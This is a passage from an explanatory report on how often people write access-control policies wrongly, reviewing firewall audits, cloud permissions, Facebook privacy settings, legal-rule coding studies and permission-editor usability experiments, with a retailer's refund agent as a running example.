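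Wool repeated the audit with a longer list of 36 errors and 84 firewalls from 2003 to 2005, made by two manufacturers. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), he reports that 42% let in Microsoft's file- and printer-sharing services, which internet worms had used to spread. Over 60% had a rule allowing some part of the network to send any type of traffic to any destination. The most common error, in over 80%, was to let more than 256 machines send email straight to the internet instead of through the company's mail server. Wool concedes that this may be appropriate in a small company.

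All 36 errors on the list are over-permissive, so a firewall that blocked all traffic would be counted as error-free. The count is also only a minimum, because a firewall can follow every general guideline and still allow something its owner meant to forbid.

More complicated firewalls had more errors. For firewalls made by Check Point, Wool measured complexity by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections, then adding the number of named machines and groups that the rules could refer to. For Cisco's firewalls he used the length of the configuration file. If C is the resulting score, this formula roughly predicts how many of the 36 errors a firewall has:

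errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(C) − 10

It predicts six errors at a score of 100 and 14 at 1,000. Wool concludes that large rule sets are too complex for administrators to manage, and recommends several small firewalls instead of one large one. Part of the pattern could also arise because a longer list of rules offers more chances to make each mistake at least once. But in the first audit, two of the simplest rule sets had six or more of the 12 errors.

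Cisco's firewall product was harder to learn than Check Point's, and administrators often ran it from a command line, yet the median Cisco firewall had six errors and the median Check Point firewall had 14. Wool's explanation is that the difficulty encouraged people to write less, which matters to anyone designing an easier policy editor. Cisco's advantage disappeared among the most complex firewalls, but only five of those were Cisco's.

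Both samples probably exaggerate the problem. The firewalls belonged to organisations that had chosen to pay for an audit, some because they felt they had lost control of their rules, and Wool had a commercial interest in showing that audits were necessary. His main reply is that worms such as Blaster spread widely even though a well-configured firewall could easily have blocked them. The data are also more than 20 years old.

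### Cloud permissions

Today's closest equivalent is the policy that a developer attaches to a program running on a cloud service. It lists the actions the program may take and the resources, such as files or databases, it may take them on. Developers can use a wildcard, a symbol that stands for everything, in either list.

*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined policies in serverless applications, which consist of small functions that the cloud provider runs on demand. A wildcard appeared among the permitted actions in 184 applications (23.3%) and among the resources in 630 (79.8%). Only 52 applications (6.6%) had separate policies for individual functions. When functions share a policy, each one gets every permission that any of them needs. These percentages work out as shares of about 790 applications, although the full dataset has 3,363.

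A wildcard is a sign of a broad policy, but it doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Some cloud actions can't be limited to a specific resource, and a developer may want a function to read every file in a store. But it is unlikely that four in five applications use resource wildcards only for these reasons. A wildcard also saves the developer from working out exactly what the program needs.

Developers find setting permissions difficult. *Mapping the Cloud* (2026) analysed roughly 251,900 posts on cloud security and privacy from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to the Internet Society, authentication and access control were the most common source of trouble. The posts show where people get stuck, but not how often they end up with the wrong policy.

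### Facebook settings and what their owners wanted

Firewall and cloud auditors have to guess what the person who wrote the rules intended. Researchers studying Facebook can ask users directly, because users choose settings that are meant to reflect their own intent.

For *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings* (2011), Liu, Gummadi and colleagues recruited 200 US users through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their software read each user's settings, then asked the user who should ideally be able to see each of up to ten of their photos. The researchers analysed randomly chosen photos separately from photos whose settings differed from Facebook's default of showing everything to everyone.

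| | Random photos (907) | Photos with non-default settings (768) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting matched the owner's wish | 37% | 39% |
| Too many people could see the photo | 49% | 33% |
| Too few people could see the photo | 15% | 28% |

People who had changed a setting were hardly more likely to have the right one, but their errors were more evenly split between too permissive and too restrictive. Among the random photos, two-thirds of the too-permissive errors were photos still on the default setting. The default seems to have affected the direction of the errors much more than their number. This favours denying by default, so that anything an author forgets to permit stays blocked.

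Some mismatches were not the user's mistake. Facebook applied one setting to a whole album, so users could not show friends one photo and hide another in the same album. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users' wishes may also have changed after they chose the settings.

Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin (2012), in *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, dealt with some of these doubts by having participants check the apparent errors themselves. They asked 65 students at Columbia University which of 12 kinds of information, such as posts about alcohol or religion, they wanted to show to or hide from four groups, ranging from friends to strangers. Software searched each student's posts for keywords and listed apparent conflicts with the settings. The students then looked at the posts and confirmed which conflicts were real.

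Every student confirmed at least one error. Of the 1,191 errors they confirmed, 778 exposed something they wanted to hide and 413 hid something they wanted to show. Before seeing these results, 95% had said that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy. This is another reason to be wary when people rate their own policies highly, as participants in the study of sketched policies did. The students planned to do nothing about 76% of the errors, so many may not have seemed serious to them.

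Years of redesign have not removed the problem. Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, asked 195 users what they thought 18 of their settings were, then compared the answers with the actual settings. All 195 were wrong about at least one, and they often believed their settings were stricter than they really were. However, this comparison measures whether people know their settings, and someone can be wrong about a setting without objecting to it.

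Facebook users are not professional administrators, but their errors show that people can get permissions wrong even when they enter the rules themselves, with no engineer to misunderstand their intent.

### Why the rates are not comparable

These percentages don't show whether developers or Facebook users get permissions wrong more often, because the studies count different things and use different criteria for what is wrong.

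| Study | What the percentage counts | How the researchers identified a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wool, second audit | Firewalls | Checklist of guidelines | 42% let in Microsoft file sharing |
| *Permissions on the Loose* | Applications | Wildcards in the policy | 79.8% had a resource wildcard |
| Liu and colleagues | Photos | Asked the owner | 63% had the wrong setting |
| Madejski and colleagues | People | Asked the owner, who then confirmed each error | 100% had at least one error |

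The unit of counting can change a result enormously. Suppose an author gets each rule wrong with probability p, independently of the other rules. The probability that a policy of n rules contains at least one wrong rule is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rule has a 2% chance of being wrong, the retailer's three-rule policy has about a 6% chance of containing an error. A policy with 79 rules, the median for the Check Point firewalls in Wool's second audit, has about an 80% chance. Someone could therefore correctly report the same author's error rate as 2% per rule or 80% per 79-rule policy. Real errors are not independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several rules, but larger policies are still more likely to contain an error.

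In the Facebook study, each of the 65 students stated 48 intentions, one for each combination of information and group, and had an average of 18 confirmed errors. Every student made at least one error, but only about 38% of the combinations were wrong. That figure overstates the share of posts with the wrong setting, because a single exposed post made the whole combination count as an error.

The studies also differ in whether anyone knew what the author of the permissions meant. Checking rules against a checklist misses those that are reasonable in general but wrong for that company, and it can flag rules the company wanted. Some researchers try to work out from the code what a program needs. *Granite* (2025), which studies automated jobs on the software-hosting site GitHub, counts a job as having too many permissions if one step receives a permission that only another step needs. This requires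 knowing what each step needs, and only 6,212 of the 12,915 jobs collected had several steps whose needs were known. A program's needs also don't show what people intend to allow. An agent that handles refunds needs to be able to issue them, but its code wouldn't show that the officer wants a $200 limit. Laboratory studies of file permissions avoid the problem by telling participants what the policy should be, but participants then don't have to decide the policy themselves.

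These studies support only the weaker claim that errors are common wherever researchers have looked. None of them gives an error rate that a compliance officer would have to improve on.

### Fixing "access denied" by granting too much

Some policies are wrong from the start, and others become wrong when someone tries to fix them. For example, a user may complain that the system refused a legitimate request, and an administrator has to find out why.

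*How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) found that many administrators worked by trial and error, changing settings until the complaint went away. In 38.1% of the problems in that research, the final change granted too much access, according to *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023). The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people tend to bring the problems they can't solve, so the rate for routine repairs may be lower.

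The same thing could easily happen at the retailer. Suppose a manager approves a $450 refund, but the approval never reaches the policy engine and the engine blocks the payment. The customer is waiting, so an engineer raises the limit in Rule 1 from $200 to $500. The refund goes through, but the agent can now pay any customer up to $500 without approval, unless the account is under fraud review.

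People rarely complain about excess permissions, so repairs made in response to complaints push policies toward more access. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes a forum question about a web server that was refusing access. The top-voted answer was to turn off the server's access control completely. The paper also shows how a less drastic fix can grant too much access. A volunteer needs to read one year's applications, and the administrator can write a new rule for that year's folder, open the folder containing every year's applications, or add the volunteer to the staff group. Each option ends the complaint, but only the first limits the volunteer to what the task requires.

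Poor error messages are part of the cause. Shen and colleagues found that in five widely used server programs, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where a program could deny access recorded no message under normal settings. The recorded messages often left out who had been refused or what they had tried to do. The researchers built a tool that adds the missing details and tested it with 32 administrators on six real problems. The administrators produced 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages.

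The tool in *Multiview* lists several possible fixes and shows who would gain access under each. In a test with 11 professionals and nine graduate students, it reduced insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0%. The people who built the tools ran both experiments, in a laboratory. Still, the reductions are so large that lack of information explains the bad fixes better than lack of skill does.

When an agent's policy blocks the refund, a useful message would include the rule that blocked it and the fact that was missing. Default deny makes this harder because the engine can't report a single blocking rule when no rule matches. A good message would have to list the rules that nearly matched, such as Rule 2, which would have allowed the refund if the approval had arrived.

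### How correct permissions go out of date

A policy can also become wrong without anyone editing it, because the organisation changes. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 13 people who managed access to files or buildings at two universities and three non-profit organisations. It gives no error rates, but it describes how the errors arise.

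Bauer and colleagues distinguish policy makers, who decide who should have access, from policy implementers, who enter those decisions into the system. At the retailer, the compliance officer is a policy maker and the engineer is an implementer. Implementers often did not know when something needed to change, and policy makers usually could not see what the system allowed.

Staff departures were a typical problem. Six of the interviewees described not hearing about staff changes that should have changed someone's access. One complained that departments would let a new employee use the account of someone who had left. Bauer and colleagues describe an employee at the French bank Société Générale who moved from compliance to trading and kept his old access rights. Each of his permissions may have been correct when he received it, but he used the old ones, along with his knowledge of the bank's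 controls, to trade far beyond his limits. The bank reported a loss of $7.2 billion in 2008.

Records also became unreliable. One department kept an index card for each person listing the keys they held, but did not update the cards when it changed a lock. At another organisation, the most complete record of the access rules was one administrator's memory. Exceptions caused particular trouble because people forgot about them, and four of the implementers tried to ban them.

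Reviews might catch such errors, but they were infrequent. One administrator sent policy makers a monthly list of who could enter which rooms. Two policy makers who regularly received such lists read them only once or twice a year, although they sometimes found people who should not have had access. They said they would like to check more often.

Changes in technology cause similar problems. Cloud providers sometimes divide one broad permission into several narrower ones, and *Permissions on the Loose* points out that a policy written before the change can grant more than it needs to. Improved defaults may not help existing policies. Check Point released a firewall version with safer initial settings, but Wool notes in the first audit that customers who upgraded kept their old, insecure rules.

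An agent's policy has the same weaknesses. A manager authorized to approve large refunds can change jobs, or an engineer can add a tool that pays customers in store credit, which a policy about refunds doesn't cover. Default deny blocks the new tool until somebody permits it, but the former manager can still approve large refunds until somebody removes that authority.

### Does this weaken the case for leaving policies to engineers?

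The evidence weakens the argument that engineers should write permissions because they are more accurate. An organisation cannot assume that its policy will be right because a technical person wrote it, and the errors Wool counted could have been avoided without knowing any company's special rules. For AI agents there is even less evidence in the engineers' favour, since the research Rashidi reviewed does not measure policy authors' mistakes, and many of the software practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed admitted to being careless with permission requests.

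But these studies don't show that a compliance officer would do as well, because none of them gave engineers and domain experts the same task and compared the results. Engineers may also write the hardest policies, in which case their high error rates reflect the difficulty of the task as much as their skill. A compliance officer managing a firewall with 600 rules would probably do worse.

The causes of the errors are more informative than the rates. Some errors occur because the person who knows the rule is not the person who enters it, and giving the compliance officer more control should reduce these. An officer would know that a manager had changed jobs, or that raising the refund limit to $500 was unacceptable. Other errors come from the number of rules and how they combine, which would be no easier for the officer. Participants in the Facebook studies knew exactly what they wanted and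 still had the wrong settings for most of their photos. Time pressure could affect both engineers and domain experts. A compliance officer might resist a hasty fix, but an operations manager with a queue of angry customers has the same reason as an engineer to grant too much.

Bauer and colleagues recommend letting policy makers directly edit only the part of the policy they are responsible for. They cite their earlier experiment, in which policy makers with a more flexible system wrote policies that were less permissive and fitted their needs better. The implementers they interviewed worried that policy makers would introduce errors, so Bauer and colleagues suggest letting implementers preview and approve each change. At the retailer, the officer would then set the refund limit and the exceptions, and an engineer would check that the approval and the fraud flag came from reliable sources.

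That arrangement gives the engineer a task suited to an engineer, but the officer must be able to see what the policy allows. The two policy makers who found people with access they shouldn't have had were reading a list of names and doors. A list of every refund an agent could make would be too long to read, so the officer needs another way to review the policy.

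## What do domain experts say when asked for a policy?

The retailer's compliance officer stated the policy in three tidy sentences that map almost one for one onto Cedar rules. Real experts have given much less tidy answers when researchers have asked for their rules.

### Twelve professors and a hiring system

For *Escape From the Matrix* (2009), Fisler and Krishnamurthi interviewed twelve professors in a computer science department about the software that handles applications for academic jobs. Applicants upload a CV and other documents, referees send letters, and professors read the files and add comments. The department was rewriting the software, and an incident the year before had made people worry about who could see what. Each interview lasted 20 to 30 minutes.

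The professors knew the work well, since all of them had reviewed applications and had recently applied for a job or written a reference. Unlike the compliance officer, they were also computer scientists, so a lack of technical training can't explain their trouble. Fisler and Krishnamurthi had the impression that the security specialists did no better than the rest.

Most of the professors stated four to six rules that would fit in the kind of table software often uses to collect permissions, but they mixed them with several other kinds of rules. In such a table, each row is a role, such as graduate student, each column is a resource, such as reference letters, and the policy writer fills in the cells with actions, such as read or update. Cedar's principal, action and resource follow the same pattern. Only one professor worked through the policy systematically, role by role. The interviewers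 gave some professors an example of an ordinary permission, others an example of information that must never reach somebody, and the rest no example, but this made no visible difference to how they talked.

Fisler and Krishnamurthi judged that the professors' first statements would have produced a dozen "underspecified, self-contradictory, and mutually inconsistent policies". Follow-up questions removed some but not all of these problems.

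### What a table of permissions leaves out

Nine of the twelve professors stated at least some rules by analogy, such as "treat X the same as Y". One wanted the technical staff to have the same access as graduate students, because some of the staff were graduate students. A table can't express "the same as", so whoever writes it has to copy one row into another, and the copy does not record the reason.

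Suppose the retailer's officer says to treat store credit like a refund, and an engineer copies the $200 refund limit into a new rule for store credit. A year later the officer lowers the refund limit to $100, but the store-credit limit stays at $200 because nothing connects the two rules. Linking the rules permanently could also cause errors. Fisler and Krishnamurthi warn that roles that are alike now may not stay alike, so somebody has to keep checking that the analogy still holds.

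Half of the professors described a purpose instead of a permission. They said support staff should have whatever access they needed to do a task, but described the task only vaguely, as fixing something. A form would make the professors choose specific actions, which they may not know. The equivalent for an agent would be "it can do whatever it needs to resolve the complaint", which an engineer could reasonably translate into access to every tool.

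Professors also spoke of "the application" as a single thing, although its parts needed different rules. Someone allowed to read the CV, for example, should not necessarily see the list of referees. A form that lists "application" as one resource would accept the professors' answer without showing that the parts need separate rules. Similarly, a retailer's "customer record" might contain both a delivery address and notes from a fraud investigation.

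The organisation chart, where organisations often start when deciding who needs access, would have been a poor guide for this department in two cases. Secretaries report to the executive staff, but they needed the application files for their work and the executive staff generally did not. Postdoctoral researchers rank between graduate students and professors, but they are often looking for jobs themselves and would have been reading about their competitors. A form that filled in permissions by seniority would have given access to both the executive staff and the postdoctoral researchers. Fisler and Krishnamurthi recommend using the chart afterwards to check the policy. If a junior role has more access than a senior one, the policy's author should confirm that this is intentional.

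Only four professors mentioned that a person's roles can overlap or change. A graduate student can apply for a job in the same department, and an applicant who gets the job could later look up the letters and comments about themselves. A table shows what each role may do, but not what should happen when somebody holds two roles or moves from one to another. The other professors were familiar with such moves, so they probably just didn't think of them. Fisler and Krishnamurthi suggest that the yearly hiring cycle kept their attention on the current round.

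The table also left out what the professors were trying to protect, which Fisler and Krishnamurthi say was often the department's reputation. Reputation is neither a role nor a resource. One professor did not want students to know who had applied, because they might publicly criticise the department for not interviewing someone. Only this professor mentioned reputation explicitly. The researchers inferred the concern from the reasons others gave, so the evidence here is weaker than for analogies.

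Still, a rule without its reason is hard to apply to new situations. If the officer's $200 limit exists to catch fraud, three refunds of $150 on one order should worry the retailer as much as one of $450. If it exists only because the accounting system handles larger payments differently, the three refunds may not matter. A form could include a box for the reason, which a policy engine would ignore but anyone editing the rule later could read.

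Asking about specific situations also helped. Fisler and Krishnamurthi classed eight of the professors as either pragmatists, who worried about getting work done, or protectionists, who reasoned from principles of confidentiality. Seven of them gave broad rules that turned out to need special cases. When given concrete scenarios, they answered in about as much detail as everyone else. The researchers therefore propose software that asks the person writing the policy questions, such as whether a role has sub-roles or a document has parts, instead of passively accepting entries.

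The professors all came from one department, and the interviewers had ties to it. The professors knew that their colleagues would discuss anything controversial before the policy became final, so they had less reason to be thorough than an officer whose rules take effect directly. Most still tried to be thorough, and half asked the interviewers which cases they had missed.

### Giving experts the same text

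The professors had no written policy to work from. An Australian research team tested whether experts agree more closely when they do have one, using the country's Copyright Act. Three legally trained research assistants, who had coded legislation together before, separately translated four sections into a formal language. The sections describe when people may use a work without the owner's permission, for purposes such as research or news reporting. Each coder defined terms, which are short statements that can be true or false, and then combined them into if-then rules. In the second week, the three met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately coded three other sections.

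*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports a similar experiment on the same Act and compares the results. Eight law students in Dhaka, Bangladesh, worked in two groups of four. They learned a fixed procedure for breaking sentences into terms, and coded some sections with the researchers monitoring them and other sections independently.

In both experiments, the researchers measured how much of the code matched, first as written and then after correcting for differences in wording.

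| | Terms, as written | Rules, as written | Terms, after correction | Rules, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, working separately | 4.3% | 0% | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Australia, after agreeing on key terms | 57.6% | 1.0% | 84.9% | 38.7% |
| Dhaka, working independently | 46.8% | 18.1% | 58.2% | 37.5% |
| Dhaka, with monitoring | 88.9% | 86.7% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

Much of the difference behind the lowest figures is only notation. Two coders might give the same idea different names, or one might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and the other as two, without changing any decision. The Australian team corrected for some of this by standardising names and tenses, and the Dhaka researchers matched terms and rules that had the same meaning. Even then, most of the rules differed unless the researchers had monitored the work.

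Some of the remaining differences were coding mistakes. The Act lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether the use of a work for research is fair. In Australian law that word creates a duty, but one of the three coders left it out. In Dhaka, some students overlooked conditions or misunderstood how a section was structured. They were working in a second language, which may have contributed. Better training or a careful reviewer could fix errors like these, because the code can be compared with a right answer.

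The coders also differed over what the law means. The Act refers to "research or study", which one Australian coder treated as a single term and another split in two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, which favours splitting them, but a coder who reads only the Act would not know that. Even court cases could not settle some other questions in advance. Whether a news report gives "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work depends on the report, so the coders marked such terms for a person to decide. Two people who understand a term like this differently can write flawless code and still produce different decisions.

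The monitored groups in Dhaka agreed almost completely, but the researchers who trained and watched both groups may have guided them toward the same answers. Both experiments were tiny, and in both, the higher agreement came on different sections from the ones people had coded without help. The percentages also don't measure accuracy, since everyone can make the same mistake. For a policy engine, a more useful measure would be how often two versions of a policy decide the same request differently.

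Medical researchers have measured accuracy more directly. In *Representing narrative evidence as clinical evidence logic statements*, giving writers instructions raised the share of clinical evidence they represented accurately from 8% to 24%. Physicians with specialist training represented radiology guidelines more accurately than others did. This supports giving the task to domain experts, although most statements were still wrong even with instructions.

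### Rules that nobody has decided

Sometimes the experts never considered a case, so coders have nothing to agree or disagree with. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of research on encoding medical guidelines, cites a study in which the guidelines explicitly covered only 12.6% of the possible patient profiles. Many of the missing profiles may be rare or medically unimportant. A doctor can use judgement in a case the guideline doesn't cover, but a program still has to return a result.

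Programmers then fill the gaps, often without realising it. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* examines how software calculates French housing benefits. The researchers could not get the official program, so they wrote their own version and discussed it with the ministry staff who write the rules. They found that developers had made small choices that nobody had noticed, including simplifications of the law, and that no one in the administration had an overview of this area of law. Asking the experts what they had originally intended would not always have helped, because on some points nobody had formed an intention.

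Cedar denies requests by default, so it blocks any request that falls into such a gap, and the block can look deliberate. If the retailer's policy blocks refunds on gift cards, a later editor cannot tell from the code whether the officer wanted this or never thought about gift cards.

### Lawyers and programmers writing together

Some researchers try to reduce both mistakes and unnoticed choices by having a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language for this purpose. The paper reports that in French government agencies, lawyers write a specification in ordinary language and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the law. The programmers then spend hours on the phone asking what the specification means. An engineer working from the compliance officer's email would be in much the same position.

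In Catala, a programming language for law, the code for each paragraph of a statute sits beside that paragraph and follows the statute's structure. One section of US tax law, for example, exempts the profit from selling a main home, then caps the exemption at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. Programmers usually put the special cases first and the general case last, but Catala lets them state the general rule and attach exceptions to it. A lawyer can then compare the code with the law one paragraph at a time. The programmer writes the code while the lawyer watches and reviews it, and Merigoux and colleagues do not expect lawyers to write it alone.

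The process is slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of that section, although they chose it because it is unusually complicated.

There is less evidence about Catala's accuracy than about how the language works. Merigoux and colleagues proved that the core steps of its compiler, which turns the code into a running program, are correct. This gives some assurance that the program does what the code states, but not that the code matches the law. They also wrote the whole calculation of French family benefits in Catala and compared it with the government's online simulator. The results agreed wherever they could compare them, but when they read the simulator's code, they found that it wrongly applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories. Working through the law paragraph by paragraph can therefore expose an error that others missed, but this one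 case does not show how often Catala programs themselves get the law wrong.

Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers can review the code. They gave 18 French law students with no programming experience a short introduction and part of the US tax example, in which they had deliberately written "at least" where the law required "at most". After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but five of them had missed the error. The researchers call this encouraging after a two-hour course, and the students did not know US tax law. But the same kind of mistake in the retailer's Rule 1 would allow every refund above $200 and block the small ones.

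Catala has since moved closer to official use. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* mentions two trial projects, one with the French family-benefits agency and one with the tax authority, but gives no accuracy figures. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that generated hundreds of thousands of test cases for Catala programs in under seven hours of computing time. A lawyer could check only a small fraction of these cases by hand.

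### Does adding an expert to the team help?

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested pairing, though not with Catala. They gave 15 teams a short extract from US bankruptcy law and asked them to build a web tool that tells people which debts bankruptcy can cancel. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student.

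The extract covers debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans. Courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately, so there was a right answer. Two of the 15 tools got it right, one from the six mixed teams and one from the nine others. The sample is too small to show whether having a legal expert on the team improves the odds, but it was not enough for five of the six mixed teams.

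In the mixed teams, the law students said nothing false about the law when they discussed it directly. The errors appeared when they passed their knowledge to their partners, mostly as outlines or flowcharts. These often failed to specify what should happen to someone with two kinds of debt, and the computer scientists treated the outline as final. One law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, but the partner replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team left the tool unchanged. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

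The successful mixed team differed in that its law student kept returning to the meaning of the law, asked how the program's files worked, and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code. Those habits may matter more than the team's composition, though one success isn't enough to prove it.

The participants were students who had at most five hours, so professional teams may do better. They also had no shared document like Catala's, with the law and the code side by side. Nobody appears to have compared the two ways of working on the same task.

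Hospital researchers have tried a simpler shared form. In *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine*, technical staff broke clinical rules into sentences made only of medical terms, numbers and the words AND, OR and NOT. Clinicians could read these sentences, and when they reviewed the first versions they found many errors in both the logic and the medicine. Escher and colleagues' teams had a similar intermediate document, but it was mostly passed from the expert to the programmer, while the hospital clinicians also got the translation back and could correct it.

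### When experts want different things

Part of the bankruptcy extract has no single correct reading. It lets people cancel student loans if repaying them would cause "undue hardship", and US courts use two tests for this, depending on the region. The Brunner test, named after a court case, is the stricter one.

None of the computer science teams recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six repeated it to the user, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left hardship out, so its tool treated every student loan as permanent. All six law students recognised the ambiguity, but five of their teams made the rule stricter to make it easier to code. Many replaced a minimal standard of living with the official poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people living above it. The sixth team referred the user to a lawyer. When Escher and colleagues asked whether a court could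 use the tools to decide cases, 15 of the 19 computer scientists said yes, but none of the law students did.

Burdon and colleagues (2024) studied the coding of Australian financial rules and distinguish computational, legal and regulatory approaches to the same text. A programmer looking for a clear threshold and a lawyer looking for what a court would accept may disagree even when both are competent. The professors also disagreed, for example about whether students should know who had applied.

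Such disagreement changes what it means for a policy to be correct, because calling a decision over-permissive or over-restrictive assumes one author with one intent. Suppose the retailer's compliance officer and operations manager each decide the same 100 refund requests, and disagree about ten. Whatever the policy does with each of those ten, it contradicts one of them. If they disagree on d requests out of n, the average of the policy's two error rates, one measured against each person, cannot be lower than

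d / 2n

which is 5% in this example. Better software cannot reduce that figure. What the officer regards as an over-permissive error may be exactly what the operations manager wanted.

The retailer therefore has to decide whose answer counts before it can measure whether a policy is right. Before anyone writes a rule, the officer and the operations manager could separately judge the same list of requests, then take their disagreements to someone with authority over both. If that person decides the answer depends on the details of each case, the policy can require a manager's approval for those requests. Yan's participants often chose "ask" even when they had a clear preference, but here approval would cover only the cases the retailer could not settle in advance.

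## How much do the interface and the rules for resolving conflicts change accuracy?

After the retailer decides whose answer counts, somebody has to enter the rules into software, and the choice of software affects how accurately they do it. In a series of experiments on file permissions, researchers gave similar people the same tasks with different tools. On some tasks, nearly everyone succeeded with one tool and nearly everyone failed with another. The tools differed in what they displayed and in how they resolved conflicts, meaning whether an allow rule or a deny rule takes precedence.

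### Stated and effective permissions in Windows

The experiments used Windows XP, in which a file or folder can have a list of rules. Each rule names a user or group and allows or denies an action such as reading or writing. When someone editing the rules selects a name, the window shows only the permissions stated for that name. The effective permissions, which result from combining all the rules, can be quite different.

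*Expandable Grids*, a project page from the Purdue University security research centre CERIAS, gives the example of a user called wesley. His own entry lets him read a file but doesn't give him permission to change it. He can change it anyway, because he belongs to a group called ProjectF, which has that permission. The researchers report that many people in their studies misread this policy. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) says that Windows could calculate the right answer, but users had to click three times to see it.

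Maxion and Reeder built Salmon, a window for setting Windows permissions that displays effective permissions alongside the rules. They compared it with the standard window in an experiment with 24 people, reported in *Improving User-Interface Dependability Through Mitigation of Human Error* (2005). On one task, 25% of people succeeded with the standard window and 100% succeeded with Salmon.

Maxion and Reeder were particularly interested in goal errors, in which a person fails to set out to do something the task requires. They distinguished these from errors in planning, in carrying out an action and in perceiving what was on the screen. Suppose an author wants to stop wesley from changing the file but never thinks to check which groups he belongs to. The author may click every box they meant to and still fail. Salmon lets the author see that wesley still has access, so they know there is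 more to do. It reduced the number of goal errors by up to 94%. Maxion and Reeder counted errors, so one person could contribute several.

### The Expandable Grid

Salmon still showed one file at a time. *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) describes an attempt to show a whole policy at once. They argue that a list of rules causes trouble because people view and edit each rule in isolation and have to work out for themselves how the rules interact.

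The Expandable Grid is a table with users and groups along the top and files and folders down the side. Each cell contains four small squares, for reading, writing, executing and deleting. Green means the policy allows the action, and red means the policy denies it. Yellow means the permission varies within a group or folder, which the policy author can expand to see the details. The colours show effective permissions, and the policy author clicks on them to change the policy.

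The experiment compared the Grid with the standard Windows window. *Visualization* (Endert, 2009), a set of teaching slides about the study, reports that the 36 participants were engineering undergraduates with no experience as system administrators. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) gives the share of people who completed each type of task correctly, with a small policy and with a large one.

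| Type of task | Small policy: Grid | Small policy: Windows | Large policy: Grid | Large policy: Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View permissions, simple | 89% | 56% | 61% | 56% |
| View permissions, complex | 94% | 17% | 100% | 39% |
| Change permissions, simple | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Change permissions, complex | 61% | 0% | 67% | 17% |
| Compare groups | 89% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Resolve a conflict, simple | 67% | 61% | 72% | 61% |
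| Resolve a conflict, complex | 89% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Simulate a US Senate security lapse | 100% | 94% | 94% | 78% |
| Test of which rule wins | 89% | 94% | 78% | 78% |

Windows worked well enough for simple changes, and people comparing groups in a large policy did better with it than with the Grid. The very large differences were all in the complex tasks. In the small policy, 89% of people resolved the complex conflict with the Grid, while nobody did with Windows. This pattern fits the argument about lists of rules, since a list should cause the most trouble when several rules affect the answer. A company that tests a policy editor only on simple rules could therefore miss its problems.

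In a more recent experiment, *Exploring Expandable-Grid Designs to Make iOS App Privacy Labels More Usable*, Zhang, Klucinec and colleagues (2024) found that a grid helped people answer questions about an app's privacy practices and do so faster. This supports the idea for reading policies, but the participants were not writing rules.

The improvement in the 2008 results could have come from either the Grid's display or its rules for resolving conflicts. As Bauer explains, the researchers had also changed the conflict-resolution method so that the most recent rule took precedence. The same group ran another experiment to separate the two effects.

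### Four ways to decide which rule wins

Reeder and colleagues describe four common methods for resolving a conflict between an allow rule and a deny rule:

- **Specificity precedence.** The rule about the narrower subject wins. A rule about one person beats a rule about a group that includes them, and a rule about one file beats a rule about the folder it is in.
- **Deny precedence.** The deny rule wins.
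- **Order precedence.** The author puts the rules in order, and the order decides which one wins. Firewalls commonly work this way.
- **Recency precedence.** The rule that somebody set most recently wins.

If several rules conflict, the system can compare every allow rule with every deny rule and grant access if at least one allow rule takes precedence over all the deny rules.

Windows combines two of these methods. If two rules cover the same file but different people or groups, the deny rule wins. If they cover a folder and a file inside it, the rule about the file wins, even if the rule about the folder names a specific person. Reeder and colleagues proposed favoring the more specific rule for both people and files, and letting the deny rule win when neither rule is more specific overall. For example, neither of two separate groups is more specific than the other, so the deny rule wins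 when their rules conflict.

### The Jana task

In one task in the 2009 experiment, Jana, a teaching assistant in a music department, complains that she can't edit a handout, and the participant has to let her read and change it.

1. Jana belongs to two groups. One has permission to use the handout, but a rule denies it to the other. Both the Windows method and the specificity method block her at this point.
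2. The participant does the obvious thing and adds a rule that allows Jana herself to use the file.
3. Under the specificity method, this solves the problem. A rule about Jana is narrower than a rule about her group, so it wins, and her squares in the Grid turn from red to green.
4. Under the Windows method, the group's deny rule still wins and nothing changes. On the Grid, the squares stay red. In the standard Windows window, Jana's entry now says that she has access, although she doesn't.
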